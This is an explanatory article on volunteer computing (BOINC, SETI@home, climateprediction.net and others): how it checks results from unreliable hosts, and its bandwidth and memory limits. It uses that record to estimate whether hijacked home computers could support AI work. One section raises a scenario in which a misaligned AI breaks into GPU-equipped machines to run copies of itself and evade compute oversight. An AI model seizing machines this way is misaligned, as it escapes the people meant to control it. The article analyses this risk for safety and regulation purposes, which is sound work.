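# Volunteer computing as evidence of what scattered consumer machines can do

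## What volunteer computing is and why it bears on AI

Volunteer computing is scientific computing on consumer devices that their owners lend over the internet. A volunteer installs a program on a desktop, laptop or phone. The program downloads a piece of work from a research project's server, runs it on the device's spare capacity, uploads the result and downloads another piece. Each device is called a host, and each self-contained piece of work is called a work unit, or job. The volunteers pay for the machines and the electricity, while the scientists pay for a server and the staff to run it.

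Anderson (2018), in *BOINC*, counted about 700,000 active devices and some 30 projects. David Anderson led the team at the University of California, Berkeley, that wrote BOINC, the software behind most of those projects. He notes that, unlike the machines in a university cluster or commercial cloud, these hosts have anonymous owners and varied hardware and operating systems. They also return jobs at unpredictable times, and they constantly join and disappear, which is called churn. A project therefore has to check the answers it receives, for instance by giving the same job to two hosts and comparing the results.

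### Chronology

The first project of this kind was the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which the programmer George Woltman founded in 1996. It looks for Mersenne primes, which are prime numbers one less than a power of two. According to the project's own history, participants in the early years requested assignments and returned results by email. In November 1996 one of them, Joel Armengaud, found a prime of 420,921 digits on an ordinary PC. Plus Magazine reported at the time that over 700 people had taken part. The search continues, and participants found its eighteenth prime in October 2024.

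SETI@home made the idea famous. David Gedye, a former graduate student at Berkeley, suggested it to Anderson in early 1995, and the project opened to the public in May 1999. Its hosts searched radio telescope recordings for artificial signals from space. Anderson (2022), in *A brief history of BOINC*, recalls that the number of volunteers passed a million and that at one point they supplied over 1,000 years of computer time per day. That equals about 365,000 computers running around the clock.

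Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford followed with Folding@home in October 2000. The project simulates how proteins fold and move, and it has attracted more than four million PCs, according to Stanford University's *Vijay Pande* page.

BOINC grew out of a problem at SETI@home. The original program combined the data analysis with the code for fetching and returning jobs, so all the volunteers had to install a new version whenever the analysis changed. Anderson wrote the core of BOINC, a general-purpose replacement, over the winter of 2001–02, and the first project to use it, Predictor@home, started in 2004. About 50 projects have used BOINC since. Around 2005 Anderson settled on the name "volunteer computing" for the whole practice, after first trying "public-resource computing".

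The largest surge came with the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Folding@home's *Project Timeline*, the network became the world's first exaFLOP computing system on 25 March 2020, at roughly 1.5 exaFLOPS.

### Operations, links and memory

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOPS is the number of these operations per second. A teraFLOPS is 10^12 per second, a petaFLOPS 10^15 and an exaFLOPS 10^18. A chip's figure depends on how many bits it uses for each number, since shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. It also depends on whether one counts nominal or delivered throughput. Manufacturers quote nominal throughput, which is the most the chip could do. Delivered throughput counts the accepted results that come back each second, and is usually much lower.

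Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, which engineers usually measure as the time for a round trip. The two are independent, so increasing a link's bandwidth moves a large file sooner but doesn't reduce the delay on a short message.

A graphics processor, or GPU, works quickly only on data held in its own fast memory. The size of that memory limits how much of an AI model one card can hold, and the memory's bandwidth sets how fast the card can feed numbers to its processor.

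The table below compares a very good home machine with the Rubin GPU, one of the accelerators companies now install in data centres. The Rubin figures come from its maker, NVIDIA. Those for the GeForce RTX 5090, the top consumer card, come from NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page and the hardware database TechPowerUp. For the home link, the table uses the median American upload speed in the first quarter of 2026, which IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* article took from the speed-testing firm Ookla.

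| | Home machine | Data-centre accelerator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on 32-bit numbers | 104.8 teraFLOPS | 130 teraFLOPS | 1.2 |
| GPU memory | 32 GB | 288 GB | 9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 11 |
| Sending data to other machines | 68 megabits/s (0.0085 GB/s) | 225 GB/s | about 26,000 |

The home card is nearly as fast as the accelerator in plain 32-bit arithmetic, but AI work mostly uses shorter numbers, for which both chips have special circuits, and there the gap is wider. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 50 petaFLOPS for inference with 4-bit numbers. Its headline figure for the home card, 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, appears to use the same format, which would make the accelerator about fifteen times faster. The difference in link speed is much larger. The 225 GB/s in the table is the slower of Rubin's two connections, and within a rack of 72, each GPU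 has 3 TB/s to its neighbours.

Most home machines are also much less powerful than the one in the table. Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* reported that in the July 2026 survey of users of Steam, the PC games store, about 26% had 16 GB of GPU memory and about 25% had 8 GB. The 16 GB figure is probably too high. HotHardware suspects it includes many machines without a separate graphics card, whose built-in graphics use the computer's ordinary memory.

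Connections outside the United States are often slower. The worldwide median on SpeedOf.Me, a browser-based speed test, is 33.9 megabits per second down and 19.9 up, with a latency of 71 milliseconds. Its method gives lower speeds than Ookla's, which typically uses several streams at once and a server inside the user's provider's network, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The best home latencies are far lower. Community Networks' *Municipal Broadband Leaves Big National ISPs in the Dust, Report Finds* gives 6 to 8 milliseconds for a fibre network in Utah. Inside a data centre, where cables run for metres, latency is measured in microseconds.

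### Many jobs, or one job quickly

How much a slow link matters depends on the work. If a project has a thousand radio recordings to search, it can send each to a different host, and the hosts don't need to communicate with each other. A slow computer delays only its own recording. This is high-throughput computing, in which, according to Anderson, the rate at which jobs finish matters, not how long each one takes. He contrasts it with work that needs a supercomputer, where the aim is to finish a single job fast.

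A weather forecast is an example of the latter. The air over one region affects the air over the next, so computers that divide the map among themselves must exchange results at every step of simulated time, and all of them wait for the slowest. Such a computation is called tightly coupled. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* gives 35 milliseconds as the latency of a typical desktop connection. A calculation of a million steps, with one round trip after each, would spend nearly ten hours waiting for messages, and neither shorter messages nor more home computers would reduce that time.

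### What AI asks of hardware

An AI language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Training uses data to adjust these parameters, while inference runs the finished model to produce output, and the two make different demands on a machine.

The simplest way to divide training among machines is data parallelism, in which each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes how this works across several sites. At each step, every site computes a gradient, which is a suggested correction for each parameter. The sites then exchange gradients and use the combined result to update all the copies before the next step begins.

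The gradient has one number for each parameter. For a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, it comes to 14 GB. The home connection in the table would need 27 minutes to send that once, and the data-centre link about 0.06 seconds. A training run takes many thousands of steps, and the plain method sends the gradient at every step. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates much less often and to compress them, so the plain method is the worst case for home computers and doesn't settle whether they can be used for training.

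Moving data constrains the largest companies too. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, training runs of up to three months become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because the time spent moving data within and between GPUs starts to dominate.

Inference speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the parameters used for that token from memory. The arithmetic takes little time by comparison. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical note on the new accelerators, lists this stage among those that gain from faster memory. The RTX 5090 could read a 14 GB model about 128 times a second, so it could generate at most about 128 tokens per second for a single conversation. The internet connection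 hardly matters here, since a question and its answer are only a few kilobytes of text.

That holds as long as the model fits on the card. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 671 GB, which would require three Rubin GPUs, 21 of the top consumer cards or 84 cards with 8 GB of memory. If home machines split the model, they would have to pass intermediate results over their internet connections for every token.

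### The question

Suppose a criminal group or a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) took control of a very large number of home computers. Would their combined computing power be useful for AI work? Jacob Steinhardt's *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* includes a scenario in which a misaligned model breaks into machines with GPUs to run more copies of itself. Training a new model on those machines would be more ambitious.

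The answer also matters for regulation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier. Governments can keep track of a few huge data centres more easily than thousands of separate computers.

There is little evidence from actual thefts, because people who run botnets, which are networks of computers under the remote control of malicious software, have little reason to publish what their machines deliver. Volunteer projects have published their results for more than 25 years. They are the largest open, measured record of consumer hardware doing useful computation, and a thief would find much the same processors, memory and home connections as these projects use. The effect of the owner's consent is a separate question, since a volunteer installs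 the program willingly and a victim will want it removed.

Reports on volunteer computing often describe a supercomputer made of home PCs, a phrase that does not distinguish how many operations the machines performed, on what kind of work, and for how long. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 exaFLOPS in 2020. Epoch AI calculates that a network sustaining that rate for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar in scale to the training of GPT-4. This is a reasonable first estimate of size, and Epoch AI considers the problem of slow links separately. But the comparison with GPT-4 holds only if the hosts would really deliver the peak rate, can apply it to training, and stay for the 100 days.

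Computers can deliver far less performance than their nominal figures suggest. The 700,000 devices in Anderson's count supplied an average of 93 petaFLOPS, or about 0.13 teraFLOPS each. In the same paper, he puts the peak performance of a current consumer computer at over 3 teraFLOPS, more than twenty times as much. Some of the difference must come from older machines and from hosts that were switched off or busy. Anyone who multiplies a number of stolen computers by their advertised peak performance will overestimate the computing power they deliver.

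Anderson considers volunteer computing less suitable for jobs with extreme memory requirements or a very high ratio of communication to computing. Training a large model in the straightforward way has both traits, while running many copies of a small model has neither. The same pool of machines could therefore be nearly useless for training the large model but quite good at running the small ones.

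Peak computing power is measured at a single moment, but training a large model takes weeks or months. Anderson recalls that SETI@home fell from about 600,000 volunteers to about 300,000 when it moved to BOINC, because people disliked the change and found the new software complicated. A training run planned for 100 days that lost half its computing power at the start would take about 200 days, assuming the remaining hosts could still hold the model and carry on.

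## How BOINC gets dependable results from unreliable home computers

A BOINC project cannot choose or inspect the computers that run its jobs. Some are slow, some make arithmetic errors, a few belong to people who fake results, and any of them may go offline permanently halfway through a job. The project therefore keeps the record of every job on its own server and plans for the chance that any copy of a job it sends out may never come back. If a copy fails, the server creates another, until an answer passes the project's checks or too many copies have failed.

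### From request to upload

The BOINC program on the host, called the client, always starts the exchange by contacting the project's server over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. According to Anderson, this lets it work behind any firewall that allows outgoing web traffic, so most volunteers don't have to reconfigure anything. The drawback is that the server can't send out work until a host contacts it. Allen, Knispel and colleagues (2013), in *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery*, note that a volunteer's computer may connect only once a week.

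Each request describes the machine's processors, operating system, memory and disk, and the share of time each processor is available. It also includes the amount of work needed to refill the client's queue, which keeps the machine busy when it is offline or the server is down.

The server then has to find a program that this machine can run. SETI@home had only two applications, but it maintained 86 versions of them for different processors, graphics cards and operating systems. BOINC matches versions to hosts with plan classes, which are functions that take a computer's description and return whether a version can run there, which processors it would use and their peak speed. A plan class might accept only certain models of graphics card with a recent driver. If several versions fit, the scheduler, the part of the server that hands out jobs, picks the one with the highest projected speed.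 Once a host has returned more than ten jobs with a given version, the scheduler bases that projection on the host's actual running times instead of its rated speed.

A host's speed also limits which jobs it can get. Anderson estimates that a job taking five minutes on one volunteer's device could take a week on another. The scheduler adds the job's expected running time to that of the work already queued on the host, and skips the job if the host would probably miss the deadline.

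Next, the client downloads the program and its input files. Attackers could use a system that installs programs on hundreds of thousands of home computers to spread malware, so program files must carry the project's digital signature. Anderson recommends that the staff keep the signing key on a computer they never connect to a network, and carry files to it on a device such as a USB stick. That way, an intruder who takes over the project's server still can't use it to run malware on the hosts.

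Input files have no such signature, which matters when a job's software arrives as part of its input, packaged in a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one). An intruder could swap the package, but the volunteer is protected because the virtual machine can't access the host's other files. BOINC has since moved further towards sending software with the job. Anderson's history of the system describes a feature introduced in 2025 that uses one general-purpose program to handle every job that uses containers, a lighter alternative to virtual machines. The scientist's program is sent with the job, so nobody has to log in to the server to install it. This is much easier for scientists, but it makes the container's isolation more important.

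The job now runs at low priority and may have to stop whenever the owner returns or switches the computer off. To avoid losing everything, the program periodically saves its state to disk, which is called checkpointing. Anderson, Christensen and Allen describe the method in *Designing a Runtime System for Volunteer Computing*. Most scientific programs regularly reach points, such as the end of a loop, where a few numbers describe the whole state of the calculation. At each of these points the program calls a BOINC function, which returns "true" if enough time has passed since the last save. If it does, the program writes a checkpoint file and resumes from there after an interruption. The client also stops any job that exceeds its limits on memory, disk space or number of operations, so a faulty program can't run on a volunteer's machine forever.

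A job's checkpoint stays on the host that wrote it, so if a volunteer uninstalls BOINC when the job is 95% complete, the replacement copy starts from zero on another machine.

A host that finishes the job uploads the output and reports the job to the server, usually along with several other finished jobs. If nothing arrives by the deadline, the server counts the copy as lost and creates a new one. Anderson suggests deadlines of a few weeks for work that isn't urgent. A shorter deadline reveals losses sooner but rules out slow hosts, and can even make the work finish later. A longer one lets slow hosts take part, but the files of unfinished jobs take up server space for longer.

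### Wrong answers, and right answers that differ

Results that arrive on time can still be wrong. In 2004 Anderson attributed the errors mainly to malfunctioning computers, typically ones that their owners had overclocked (run faster than the processor's rated speed), and occasionally to malicious participants. Volunteers are unpaid, but they have a motive to cheat because projects award points, called credit, for completed work, and volunteers compete over their rankings.

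Kondo, Araujo and colleagues (2006), in *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids*, measured how common errors are. They ran a test application through BOINC on about 4,400 hosts for three months and analysed the 600 or so that had supplied more than a week of processor time. On average, about 0.2% of results were bad. Their checks could detect only files with the wrong format or impossible values, so the true rate may have been higher.

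Even an error rate of 0.2% is too high for many purposes. A study that combined 1,000 such results would have about an 86% chance of including at least one error. Projects can't solve this by banning every host that makes an error, because about 35% of hosts returned at least one bad result during the three months. Kondo and colleagues calculated that banning them all would cut valid throughput by about 40%. Banning only the worst tenth of these hosts would reduce it by less than 5% and remove 70% of the errors, but projects would still need another way to catch the rest.

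BOINC's standard check is replication. The server sends the same job to two unrelated hosts and accepts the answer if they agree. If they don't, it sends a third copy, and keeps sending more until enough results match or it reaches a limit. It never sends two copies of a job to the same volunteer, who could otherwise confirm a faked result with a second fake. If each host errs independently on 0.2% of jobs, both copies will be wrong only about four times in a million, and the server would accept a wrong answer only if the two matched. Kondo and colleagues found no sign that hosts tended to fail together, though an organised group of cheats could return false results together.

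Replication alone is not enough for some jobs. In a search for prime numbers, nearly every candidate fails, so a cheating volunteer could return "not prime" every time without doing any work and would usually match an honest one. Projects can prevent this by also requiring some intermediate numbers from the calculation. Some physical simulations can be checked with less computing than replication takes, for example by testing whether the simulated system has conserved its energy.

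Comparing answers is harder because processors and mathematical libraries round numbers in slightly different ways, so two computers can disagree when both are working correctly. In many calculations the differences stay small, and a project can write a comparison function that accepts any two results within a set tolerance. In a simulation of moving molecules, however, a tiny rounding difference grows with each step until two working computers give quite different positions for the same atoms, and no tolerance would distinguish these differences from errors.

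Michela Taufer, who created Predictor@home, came up with the solution, which BOINC calls homogeneous redundancy. The server sorts hosts into classes whose members give identical results for the application in question. Once one host has received a job, the server sends the other copies only to hosts of the same class. The coarse version groups machines by operating system and processor manufacturer, and the finer one also by processor model. The results then have to match exactly. This leaves fewer hosts to choose from for the other copies, and comparing results can't reveal a fault that every machine in the class shares.

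Climate researchers have a related problem, because they look for small differences between large sets of simulations. Climateprediction.net's *Technical FAQs* explain that identical models give very slightly different results on different operating systems. This could bias the comparison if one set had run mostly on Windows and the other mostly on Linux. The project therefore decided to use a single operating system for each new regional application.

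### The cost of checking

Suppose 90% of the job copies a server sends out come back correct and on time. A job that needs two matching results will then take 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2 copies on average, so more than half of the volunteers' computing goes to duplicates and failures.

BOINC can avoid most of this duplicate computing with adaptive replication. For each host and program version, the server counts how many results in a row have agreed with another host's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server accepts some of that host's results unchecked, and it checks fewer as the count rises. It keeps a separate count for each version because a computer can be reliable on its main processor but unreliable on its graphics card.

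If a project spot-checks only 5% of its jobs in this way, the average job requires 1.05 good results, or about 1.17 copies (1.05 ÷ 0.9). The same hosts can then complete nearly twice as many jobs. But this calculation holds only if the server detects every bad copy. The server can detect a copy that crashes or disappears, but it can't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one on an unchecked job. The saving is safe when nearly all of the failing 10% are crashes and losses, which fits the low error rate that Kondo and colleagues measured.

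Adaptive replication is weakened by its assumption that a host with a good record will stay reliable. Kondo and colleagues found that error rates changed a great deal over time. About half of the hosts that made errors in one period had made none in the period before. One possible reason is heat, since an overclocked processor may work perfectly until a long job makes it too hot. If a project checks one job in twenty, a host that starts to fail will on average get 19 wrong answers accepted before a check catches one. Anderson maintains that adaptive replication can keep the overall error rate low even with malicious volunteers. A few stray errors do no harm to many projects, but those that can't tolerate them need full replication.

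Projects have made different choices about replication. Einstein@Home, which looks for neutron stars, shares its gravitational-wave search with a large scientific collaboration. According to a post in the project's forum thread *Quorum of one?*, the collaboration discussed adaptive replication at least twice and voted strongly against it each time. The post also puts the rate of invalid results in a search for radio pulsars, which ran largely on graphics cards, at twenty times that of the other searches.

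MilkyWay@home chose to check only some of its results. Its hosts test candidate solutions, and only the best ones influence the rest of the search. Travis (2010) announced in *adaptive validation* that the project would continue to check every result that improved the search, and that how often it checked the others would depend on the host's record. According to an earlier explanation on the MilkyWay@home forum, a host with a perfect record still had 10% of these other results checked, and probably under 5% of results improved a mature search. This policy is sensible because a result wrongly reported as an improvement would send the search in the wrong direction, while one wrongly reported as a failure usually means losing only one candidate.

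### Large files and very long jobs

Replication multiplies the data a project must send as well as the computing, and some projects already have large files. In Einstein@Home, many jobs use the same large input file, so Bruce Allen, the project's founder, designed locality scheduling. The client keeps the file on the host's disk until the server allows its deletion and lists it in later requests for work. The scheduler then gives preference to jobs that use that file. When Einstein@Home introduced the method, it told volunteers that their computers would no longer have to download a new large file for each job.

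Climateprediction.net had the opposite problem, with jobs that took up to six months on some computers. Each stretch of simulated climate starts from the end of the one before, so if a job were split, the next host would have to wait for the previous one to finish and then download its large output files. The project therefore kept the long jobs and added trickle messages, short reports that a program sends while it is still running. A global model sends around 100 of them per job, each up to 100 kilobytes, and volunteers receive credit for each one without waiting for the job to end. The program also sends larger output files at intervals, so some results are saved even if the host never finishes.

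Frequent checkpoints also matter more for such jobs. The climate programs save their state every 144 steps, or three days of simulated weather. An interruption loses at most about an hour of work at the average speed of one of the regional models.

If two copies of a six-month job diverge in the first week, comparing only their final answers wastes months of computing. Kondo and colleagues analysed a scheme in which hosts send the server a short digest, or fingerprint, of the data at each checkpoint, so that it can detect a disagreement early and restart the faulty copy. In their simulations, this saved 20% to 45% of the time for jobs with many checkpoints.

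### What the design takes for granted

All of these methods require that a project can discard one copy of a job and run another without disturbing the rest of the work, which is possible only because the hosts never exchange data with each other. Allen and colleagues list this lack of communication first among their technical conditions for a suitable problem. Climateprediction.net, whose models are tightly coupled, tells its volunteers that even a local network drive would be too slow for sharing one model between computers.

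Kanna, Subhlok and Gabriel tried to lift this restriction. *Redundancy Tolerant Communication on Volatile Nodes* describes a way for programs on different BOINC hosts to exchange messages even when some of them are running in duplicate or have restarted. They tested it on a set of benchmarks and a molecular simulation, so communication between unreliable hosts is possible in principle. But Anderson, who worked with the Houston group, doubts that its system would have performed well on real home computers, which differ greatly in speed and fail at random, and says nobody ever used it.

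Each job must also fit on one machine. In 2013 Allen and colleagues recommended using only about 100 megabytes of memory, so that the owner wouldn't notice the program, and about 10 megabytes for the checkpoint. Home computers have far more memory now, and projects can ask for more of it, but BOINC has no standard way to spread one job over the memory of several hosts. A small language model could fit on one host, but DeepSeek v3, at 671 GB, is too large.

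BOINC also does not directly support jobs that depend on the results of other jobs. It is built for high-throughput computing and does not guarantee when any particular job will finish. In the earlier example, 1,000 jobs each need two good results, 10% of copies are lost, and the deadline is two weeks. After two weeks, about 190 jobs will still be incomplete. The server replaces the missing copies, which leaves about 20 jobs incomplete after four weeks and about two after six. If the next stage of the research needs all 1,000 results, it has to wait for the last few while nearly all the hosts have nothing left to do for this batch. Anderson calls this the straggler effect. Sending the final jobs to fast, reliable hosts would reduce it, but BOINC had no mechanism for doing so in 2018.

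Slow hosts hardly matter when jobs are independent, because the other hosts move on to new work. But extra hosts don't help when each job starts from the previous job's result, so a hundred jobs that each take a day to come back will take a hundred days.

Some kinds of search can partly avoid this. A genetic algorithm tests a population of candidate solutions and combines the best into a new generation, which normally means waiting for every test to finish. Travis Desell, who developed MilkyWay@home, changed the method so that a new generation could begin before the old one had ended. The hosts still contribute to one evolving search, and a late result doesn't hold up the others. This works because the search can progress with whatever results have arrived, unlike a weather forecast or training in which every machine needs the latest update before it continues.

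Finally, a central server coordinates the hosts' work. Anderson objects to calling BOINC "peer-to-peer" because hosts don't communicate directly with each other. The server's database holds the state of every job, and a separate program keeps about a thousand jobs ready in memory so that the scheduler doesn't have to search the database for each request. This way, even a single server machine can hand out hundreds of jobs per second. If one part of the server fails, its work accumulates until that part restarts, while the hosts continue with the jobs in their queues.

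The server's internet connection is often a tighter limit than its processing speed. Allen and colleagues calculated that if an application needs one megabyte of data per hour per processor core, a server with a one-gigabit connection can keep at most 360,000 cores busy. At 100 megabytes per hour, the same connection supports only 3,600 cores. Projects can add servers or store files elsewhere, and climateprediction.net has its hosts send results directly to collaborators in other countries. The amount of computing per byte still determines how many hosts a project can use with the connections it has.

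## SETI@home and the kinds of work that suited donated computers

Most of the recordings that SETI@home searched for alien signals came from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, a fixed dish 305 metres across. The project's equipment recorded during other astronomers' observations and did not control where the telescope pointed. Most searches of this kind analyse the signal at the telescope with specialised electronics. SETI@home recorded the raw signal and sent it to volunteers instead. This gave the project far more computing for each second of recording, but all the data had to pass through home internet connections, which determined much of the design.

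### Cutting up the radio band

In *SETI@home*, Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) describe how the project divided its recordings. From 2006 the telescope had a receiver with seven beams, each of which picked up two polarisations, so the project recorded 14 streams of data at once. Each stream covered a band 2.5 MHz wide around 1.42 GHz, the frequency at which hydrogen atoms in space emit radio waves. The team reasoned that astronomers on other planets would probably observe at this frequency too, making it a good choice for a deliberate signal. The project stored the data on disk drives, which it shipped to Berkeley.

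A program called the splitter divided each stream of telescope data into 256 sub-bands of about 9.8 kHz and cut each sub-band into stretches of 107 seconds. One stretch of one sub-band made one work unit. The signals the project was looking for could fit inside a unit because they are at most 1,221 Hz wide and a fixed point in the sky typically took about 13 seconds to cross one of the telescope's beams. To avoid cutting a signal in half, the splitter made successive units overlap by about 20 seconds, so no host ever needed data from a neighbouring unit. With the overlap, each unit added only 87 seconds of new recording, and the project had to send out about 23% more units.

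A work unit contains 2^20 (about a million) samples. At four bits each, they take up 0.52 MB, and the text encoding the project typically used brings the file to about 0.7 MB.

The hosts did a lot of computing on this small file. A transmitter on a rotating planet accelerates relative to the Earth, so the frequency of its signal drifts, much as a siren's pitch changes when an ambulance passes. The program corrected the data for one possible drift rate, measured the power at each frequency, and then repeated the process for as many as 123,000 rates. It also used 15 frequency resolutions, from 0.075 Hz for steady signals to 1,221 Hz for very brief ones. To find regular pulses, it cut the recording into equal lengths and added them together, so that a faint repeating pulse would build up while the noise averaged out. The frequency measurements and the pulse search each took about half of the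 operations.

Each host sent back only a short list of detections, which are brief moments when the power at some frequency was improbably high. The program stopped if the list reached 30, because so many detections in one unit almost always came from radio interference on Earth. The team also tried the program on a recording of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, the most distant human-made radio transmitter. The program stopped at 30 detections with the limit in place and found 1,058,290 when the team removed it.

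SETI@home performed roughly 6 × 10^23 operations in total. Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, a companion paper about the later stages of the analysis, count 1.97 billion work units. That is about 3 × 10^14 operations per unit, or more than 400 million for each byte that a host downloaded. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the total presumably includes the second copies that the project ran to check its results.

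All this computing made the search deep but narrow. SERENDIP VI, a conventional instrument at the same telescope, covered 280 MHz, 112 times as much of the radio spectrum as SETI@home. But according to Korpela and colleagues, SETI@home could detect steady signals about eight times weaker and follow signals that drifted by up to 100 Hz per second, compared with 0.6 for SERENDIP VI.

The project couldn't simply widen its band, because it would have had to send the extra data over the network. Outgoing work units filled its first internet connection, which carried 100 megabits per second, so the team had to rent one ten times as fast. The 1.97 billion units from 2006 to 2020 average about 4.5 per second. Sending each unit once takes an average of 25 megabits per second, and covering 280 MHz in the same way would have taken about 2.8 gigabits per second.

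SETI@home's division of its data into 256 frequency sub-bands also suited only one kind of search. A sister project, Astropulse, used the same recordings to look for short pulses that spread across many frequencies. The division would have scattered such a pulse over all the sub-bands, so each Astropulse work unit had to contain the full 2.5 MHz.

### From 12 billion detections to 92 targets

Korpela and colleagues put the volunteers' computing power at about 10^15 operations per second, or 1 petaFLOPS. That is a generous rounding, since their own figures rise from about 0.1 petaFLOPS in 2006 to 0.6 in 2020.

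The hosts produced 12.1 billion detections, nearly all of them meaningless. The team had set the thresholds so that pure noise would produce about one detection of each of five types per work unit, which adds up to billions over the whole project. Many other detections came from radars and other transmitters on Earth. A real signal from another star should appear again when the telescope returns to the same point in the sky, at a frequency that fits the motion of a planet. The next stage therefore had to compare detections that were sometimes years apart.

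This stage did not run on the volunteers' computers. The team first removed interference, for example by discarding signals that appeared at the same frequency while the telescope pointed in different directions. According to Anderson and colleagues, this took about 15 hours on a single machine with 56 processors. The team then used Atlas, a computing cluster at the Albert Einstein Institute in Hanover, to search for groups of matching detections. They divided the sky into small patches and the work into about 250,000 jobs of 64 patches each. A job took 1,120 seconds on average, so 2,000 processors could finish them all in 1.6 days.

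These jobs were independent and, by SETI@home's standards, few. Together they needed about nine years of processor time. At its peak, SETI@home received over 1,000 years of computer time per day, enough to do the whole search in about a quarter of an hour.

The volunteers' computers were unsuitable mainly because the team needed each set of results quickly. An early version of the software took years to run, so the team could not improve the method by trial and error. In 2016 they began to redesign it, aiming for a complete run in about a day. Anderson told Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, that a run then took two days and had to be repeated hundreds of times because many of their first ideas worked badly. If each run had taken a month on home computers, a hundred runs would have taken more than eight years.

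The comparison also requires all the detections in one place. Before each stage, the software sorted billions of records, first by time and then by position in the sky. A host that holds only 107 seconds of one sub-band can't do this sorting or comparison.

Volunteers' computers did the first stage of the analysis, but the scientists still needed a way to use the output. heise online's *SETI@home publishes results from 21 years of distributed computing* quotes Anderson as saying that the team had no idea how to do the second part until about 2016. By then the computers had been producing detections for 17 years.

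The final run on the real data gave about 20 million groups of detections. Experts looked at the thousand or so top-ranked groups and picked out roughly 200. Since Arecibo collapsed in December 2020, the only telescope sensitive enough to check them has been FAST, a 500-metre dish in China. The team got 23 hours of observing time there, enough for 92 candidates at 15 minutes each. News reports usually round this to 100.

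FAST has not confirmed any of them. Accounts of its progress differ. EarthSky reports that the telescope has been observing the candidates "since July", and Local News Matters quotes Anderson as saying that half of them had been checked. Anderson and colleagues, whose own record is the better source, give a start date of 24 September 2022 and had checked 80 when they wrote the paper in 2025. The latest news is from May 2026, when Howell (2026) reported in *China's Telescope is Double-Checking Old SETI@Home Signals* that Eric Korpela had not heard from his Chinese colleagues and took this to mean they had found nothing significant. The team was discussing whether to add a few more candidates.

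To judge how significant this silence is, the researchers added 3,000 artificial signals to the data and ran the analysis again. For each type of signal, the software ranked at least 80% of those above a threshold strength among the top candidates. Anderson told heise online that the project would have found any signal above a certain strength, and the test broadly supports him, at least for continuous signals within the 2.5 MHz band. But the threshold depends heavily on the width of the signal. The search was most sensitive to signals narrower than about 0.1 Hz, and it reached that sensitivity in only about 2% of the sky. Elsewhere the telescope was moving too fast to measure any one point for long enough, a limit that more home computers would not have removed.

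### A test for other kinds of work

SETI@home's work units suited home computers because they needed so much computing for so little data. The same comparison can be made for any job. Suppose a job needs F operations and has to send or receive D bytes. The host performs S operations per second, and its connection carries B bytes per second. The computing then takes F/S seconds and the transfer takes D/B seconds. If the host can't do both at once, then

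share of time spent computing = 1 / (1 + D·S / (F·B)).

The share is one half when F/D, the number of operations per byte, equals S/B. Jobs with many more operations per byte keep the processor busy, and jobs with far fewer leave it waiting for data transfers.

For a SETI@home unit, F is about 3 × 10^14 and D is about 0.7 MB. The version of the program that did most of the work on Windows computers ran on NVIDIA graphics cards and had a median running time of 548 seconds, which makes S about 0.55 teraFLOPS. At the worldwide median download speed of 33.9 megabits per second, B is 4.2 MB per second. The ratio D·S / (F·B) is then about 0.0003, so the host spends 99.97% of its time computing. Uncertainty in F doesn't affect this result, because F/S is the running time, which the project measured.

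The result also holds on much slower connections. A 56-kilobit dial-up modem would need 100 seconds to download the unit. The version for ordinary processors took a median of 8,229 seconds to process a unit, so it would still spend nearly 99% of its time computing. The figure for the graphics card would be lower, at 85%, because it finishes each unit sooner and has to wait for downloads more often.

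A different job might compute for one second on the same graphics card and then need to send 10 MB to other hosts before continuing. At the worldwide median upload speed of 19.9 megabits per second, sending takes four seconds, so the card computes only 20% of the time. This job performs about 55,000 operations per byte, roughly 8,000 times fewer than SETI@home.

A faster processor hardly helps. If the card were ten times as fast, computing would take 0.1 seconds but the transfer would still take four, so each round would take 4.1 seconds instead of 5. The card would be busy 2.4% of the time. In a data centre, with a link of 225 GB per second, the same transfer would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Training an AI model by plain data parallelism resembles this second job but exchanges far more data each time.

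The formula overestimates the time lost on some jobs and underestimates it on others. A BOINC host keeps a queue and can download the next job while it works on the current one, so in practice it loses time only if downloading takes longer than computing. The job that exchanges data every second can't download ahead if each step depends on what the other hosts have just sent.

The formula also ignores latency. The average round trip on SpeedOf.Me's test is 71 milliseconds. At that latency, a host that exchanges even a tiny message after every second of work spends 93% of its time computing. If it exchanges one after every millisecond of work, the share falls to 1.4%. When many hosts work in step, the formula should use the S and B of the worst machine in the group.

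### How other projects divided their work

The other large projects also divided their problems so that little data had to cross the network, though they did so in quite different ways.

Einstein@Home does better on the test than its large input files suggest, because locality scheduling in effect reduces D. If a host downloads a 100 MB file in 24 seconds and uses it for 20 jobs, the transfer takes just over a second per job. In 2010, computers belonging to project volunteers in Iowa and Germany found the pulsar PSR J2007+2722, a neutron star that spins about 41 times per second, in data from Arecibo.

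The parts of a Climateprediction.net model are tightly coupled, so the project gave each host a complete model with slightly different settings. Anderson considers this a remarkable achievement because the model was a giant Fortran program that had previously run only on supercomputers. The progress reports from one job total at most about 10 MB, which takes four seconds to upload. Even a gigabyte of results would upload in less than seven minutes, while the computing takes up to six months.

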